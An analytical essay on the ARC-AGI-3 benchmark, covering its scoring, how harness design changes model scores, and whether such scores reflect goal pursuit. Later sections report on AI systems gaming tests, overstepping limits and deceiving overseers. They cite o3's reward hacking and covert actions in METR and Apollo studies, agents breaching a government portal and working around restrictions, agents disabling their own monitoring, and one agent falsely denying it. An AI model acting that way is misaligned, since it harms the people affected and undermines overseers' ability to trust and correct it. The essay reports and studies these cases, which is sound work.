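ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing goal pursuit than the earlier versions because its player has to act. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game allows only some of the possible controls, which are five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

The player doesn't know what the keys do, which object it controls, or how to win. The opening level serves as a tutorial and is easy enough that random play sometimes beats it. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers tested each game on ten members of the public and considered only games that at least two of them finished. They built 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private.

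The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. For each level, *ARC-AGI-3* ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle. With h for that person's actions and a for the model's, the score is:

> level score = (h / a)², with h / a capped at 1.15

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but the software stops a model at five times the human count, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, so a player that completes the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%.

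A model can therefore make some progress and still score low. If it beat only the first of five levels in every game and took twice as many actions as the human baseline, it would score 1.7%. A model must do better than the average person to get full marks, because the baseline excludes everyone who gave up on a level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

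The scoring counts actions in the game but not reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the squared penalty favours planning outside the game over trial and error within it. A player that kept exploring out of curiosity after finding the way to win would lose points.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

The best commercial models could hardly play when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Some much simpler programs had done better on a preview the previous summer. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen. It explored as widely as it could and hoped to stumble on a win, so it made progress without working out any goal. (The preview games differed from the final ones, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.)

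That spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose very fast:

| Model | Score published | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
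| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The December scores come from Faisal, who also reports that Tufa Labs won the offline contest with 72.56% on the private games. The two columns of scores differ in the harness used, which is the software that sends the model each screen, stores its notes and passes on its actions.

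ARC Prize wanted this software to be as plain as possible, so it gave every model the same basic setup. Before launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that scores from a tailored harness reflect the ingenuity of the people who wrote it.

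OpenAI objected that a bare setup is not neutral, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 screens at one character for each of a screen's 4,096 cells. After that, the model began to lose its record of the tutorial level unless it had copied the lesson into its notes.

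OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises the older part of the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and ARC Prize doesn't accept them as a measure of progress, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the two harnesses, which were run on the same games.

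ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games with the standard harness and with OpenAI's adapter, which keeps the reasoning and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, achieved at different levels of reasoning effort. At matching levels, the gap was 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high and 60 at medium. More reasoning made up for some of the memory missing from the standard harness, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none.

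Constantin also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including her own, printed between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. About 55 points of the difference therefore came from the new model and the other 37 from the adapter.

The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, since none of them gets software tuned by its own developer. The adapter score is a better guide to what a model could do in the world, because customers use the model with its memory intact.

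Astra played far more efficiently when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves, even though its weights were the same. This matters for goal pursuit because an agent can't stick to a plan it has forgotten. Some of what looks like persistence in a model therefore comes from that software, and an operator can add or remove it without training.

### What finding the win condition shows

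*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the four abilities it tests, and describes it as choosing a target based on the player's "own intrinsic drive" and cues from the game. But the drive comes from the prompt, which is the same for every model and begins: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The test therefore doesn't show whether a model has goals of its own. The model has to work out what winning consists of, and it can tell when it has succeeded because it receives the number of the level it has reached.

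By September, ARC Prize was describing goal-setting more modestly, as identifying target states when rewards are sparse, which is closer to what the games measure. Working out a goal shows understanding, but it doesn't show whether the system cares about that goal. A new employee can work out what a manager wants from the manager's reactions, whether or not they care about it, and a fraudster needs the same understanding of a victim.

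Still, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence about goal pursuit than a high score on the grid puzzles, because the player has to explore, plan, and revise the plan when something unexpected happens. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A system that can do this could pursue a goal effectively in an unfamiliar setting, if it had a goal. It already pursues one while it plays, but only in the limited sense that a chess program pursues checkmate.

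The games can't show whether a model keeps pursuing a goal after the game ends. The only goal in a game is to win, and the tester chose that goal. A model that secretly wanted something else and a model that wanted nothing could both play well, so a high score doesn't distinguish between them.

The score also doesn't measure how a player wins. In 2019 Chollet listed risk as a separate kind of efficiency, for settings where gaining experience is dangerous. ARC-AGI-3 uses the number of actions to account for risk, on the reasoning that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. That works in a game where the worst result is a lost life. But on a company's servers, one action can delete a database, and a careful agent might take ten actions to check first.

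The scoring also counts exploits as wins. The designers' example is a level that takes a person 20 actions and that a model beats in two by using a flaw in the game. They cap the ratio of human to model actions at 1.15 so that one such level can't distort the average, but the exploit still earns the maximum. The scoring also gives no credit for caution itself. One of the leading open entries in mid-2026 had an option that made the model prefer safe, reversible moves when it was unsure, but ARC Prize reports that the entry's best run had this and all its other extra features switched off.

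### What tests of o3 found

Behavioural tests can measure whether a model does a task the way its user meant, which the ARC score does not. The released o3 is a useful example because several groups examined its behaviour.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often o3 engaged in reward hacking, which means obtaining a high score without doing the work, for instance by tampering with how its result was measured. This happened in about 30% of o3's attempts at a set of AI research tasks and in under 1% of its attempts at a larger and more varied set of software tasks. METR suggests the difference may arise because o3 could see exactly how it would be scored on the research tasks.

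METR also described one of these cases to o3 and asked ten times whether the behaviour matched what the user wanted. o3 answered no every time. It had acted against a goal it could identify, which is direct evidence that a model can work out a user's goal without adopting it. This is weaker evidence that o3 had a goal of its own, because training had rewarded high scores, and a habit of chasing them could produce the same behaviour without any wider aim.

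*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measures covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user or secretly breaking a rule. Such behaviour is harder to explain as score-chasing. o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases. The researchers then trained it to consider a written set of rules against deception before acting, and the rate fell to 0.4%. Some of that improvement may be superficial, because the trained model often reasoned that someone might be testing it, and it behaved better when it reasoned this way.

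### What happened outside the tests

In 2026, companies began to disclose misbehaviour by agents at work. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the most serious case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, and the government didn't find out until September. Later in October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

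Anthropic made a similar disclosure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

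Most of these accounts describe an agent that pursued an assigned task and treated a restriction as another obstacle. OpenAI said that its monitoring cases might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation for them. On that reading, the agents did not have goals of their own, but Bostrom's argument applies to assigned goals too. An agent that weakens its monitoring to finish an assigned task removes the same safeguard as one that does so to pursue its own goal.

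A false denial is harder to explain as persistence, since it doesn't help finish the task. It may be a learned tendency to give the answer that sounds best, or concealment, and a single case isn't enough to tell which.

In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

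### Whether conduct follows the scores

The results for o3 don't fit the idea that ARC scores track goal pursuit. If they did, one would expect a model's conduct to change when its score changed and otherwise stay much the same. But o3, with the same ARC score, reward-hacked about 30% of the time on one set of tasks and less than 1% of the time on another. Further training in rules about honesty, which no grid puzzle tests, then cut its covert actions by a factor of about 30.

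Comparisons between models are less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on METR's programming tasks, would count as a high scorer on ARC-AGI-2 but a low scorer on ARC-AGI-3. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far from the company's most capable, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website.

The disclosed incidents can't show whether ARC scores correlate with rule-breaking. The companies published cases without saying how many jobs the agents had completed, so incident rates can't be calculated. The most capable models also get the longest jobs and the widest access, which gives them more chances to do harm even if they are no more inclined to. A fair test would give models with different ARC scores the same jobs, permissions and harness, and count how often each one broke a rule.

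METR accepted that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, largely because of what the models could not do. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was then about 8%, but by December an Anthropic model had reached 81.2%. The games measure exploration and planning in unfamiliar surroundings, and a safety argument that depends on models being bad at such things needs rechecking when they improve this quickly. However, the games don't measure the abilities METR was worried about, and a model can explore a puzzle well without being able to evade a security team.
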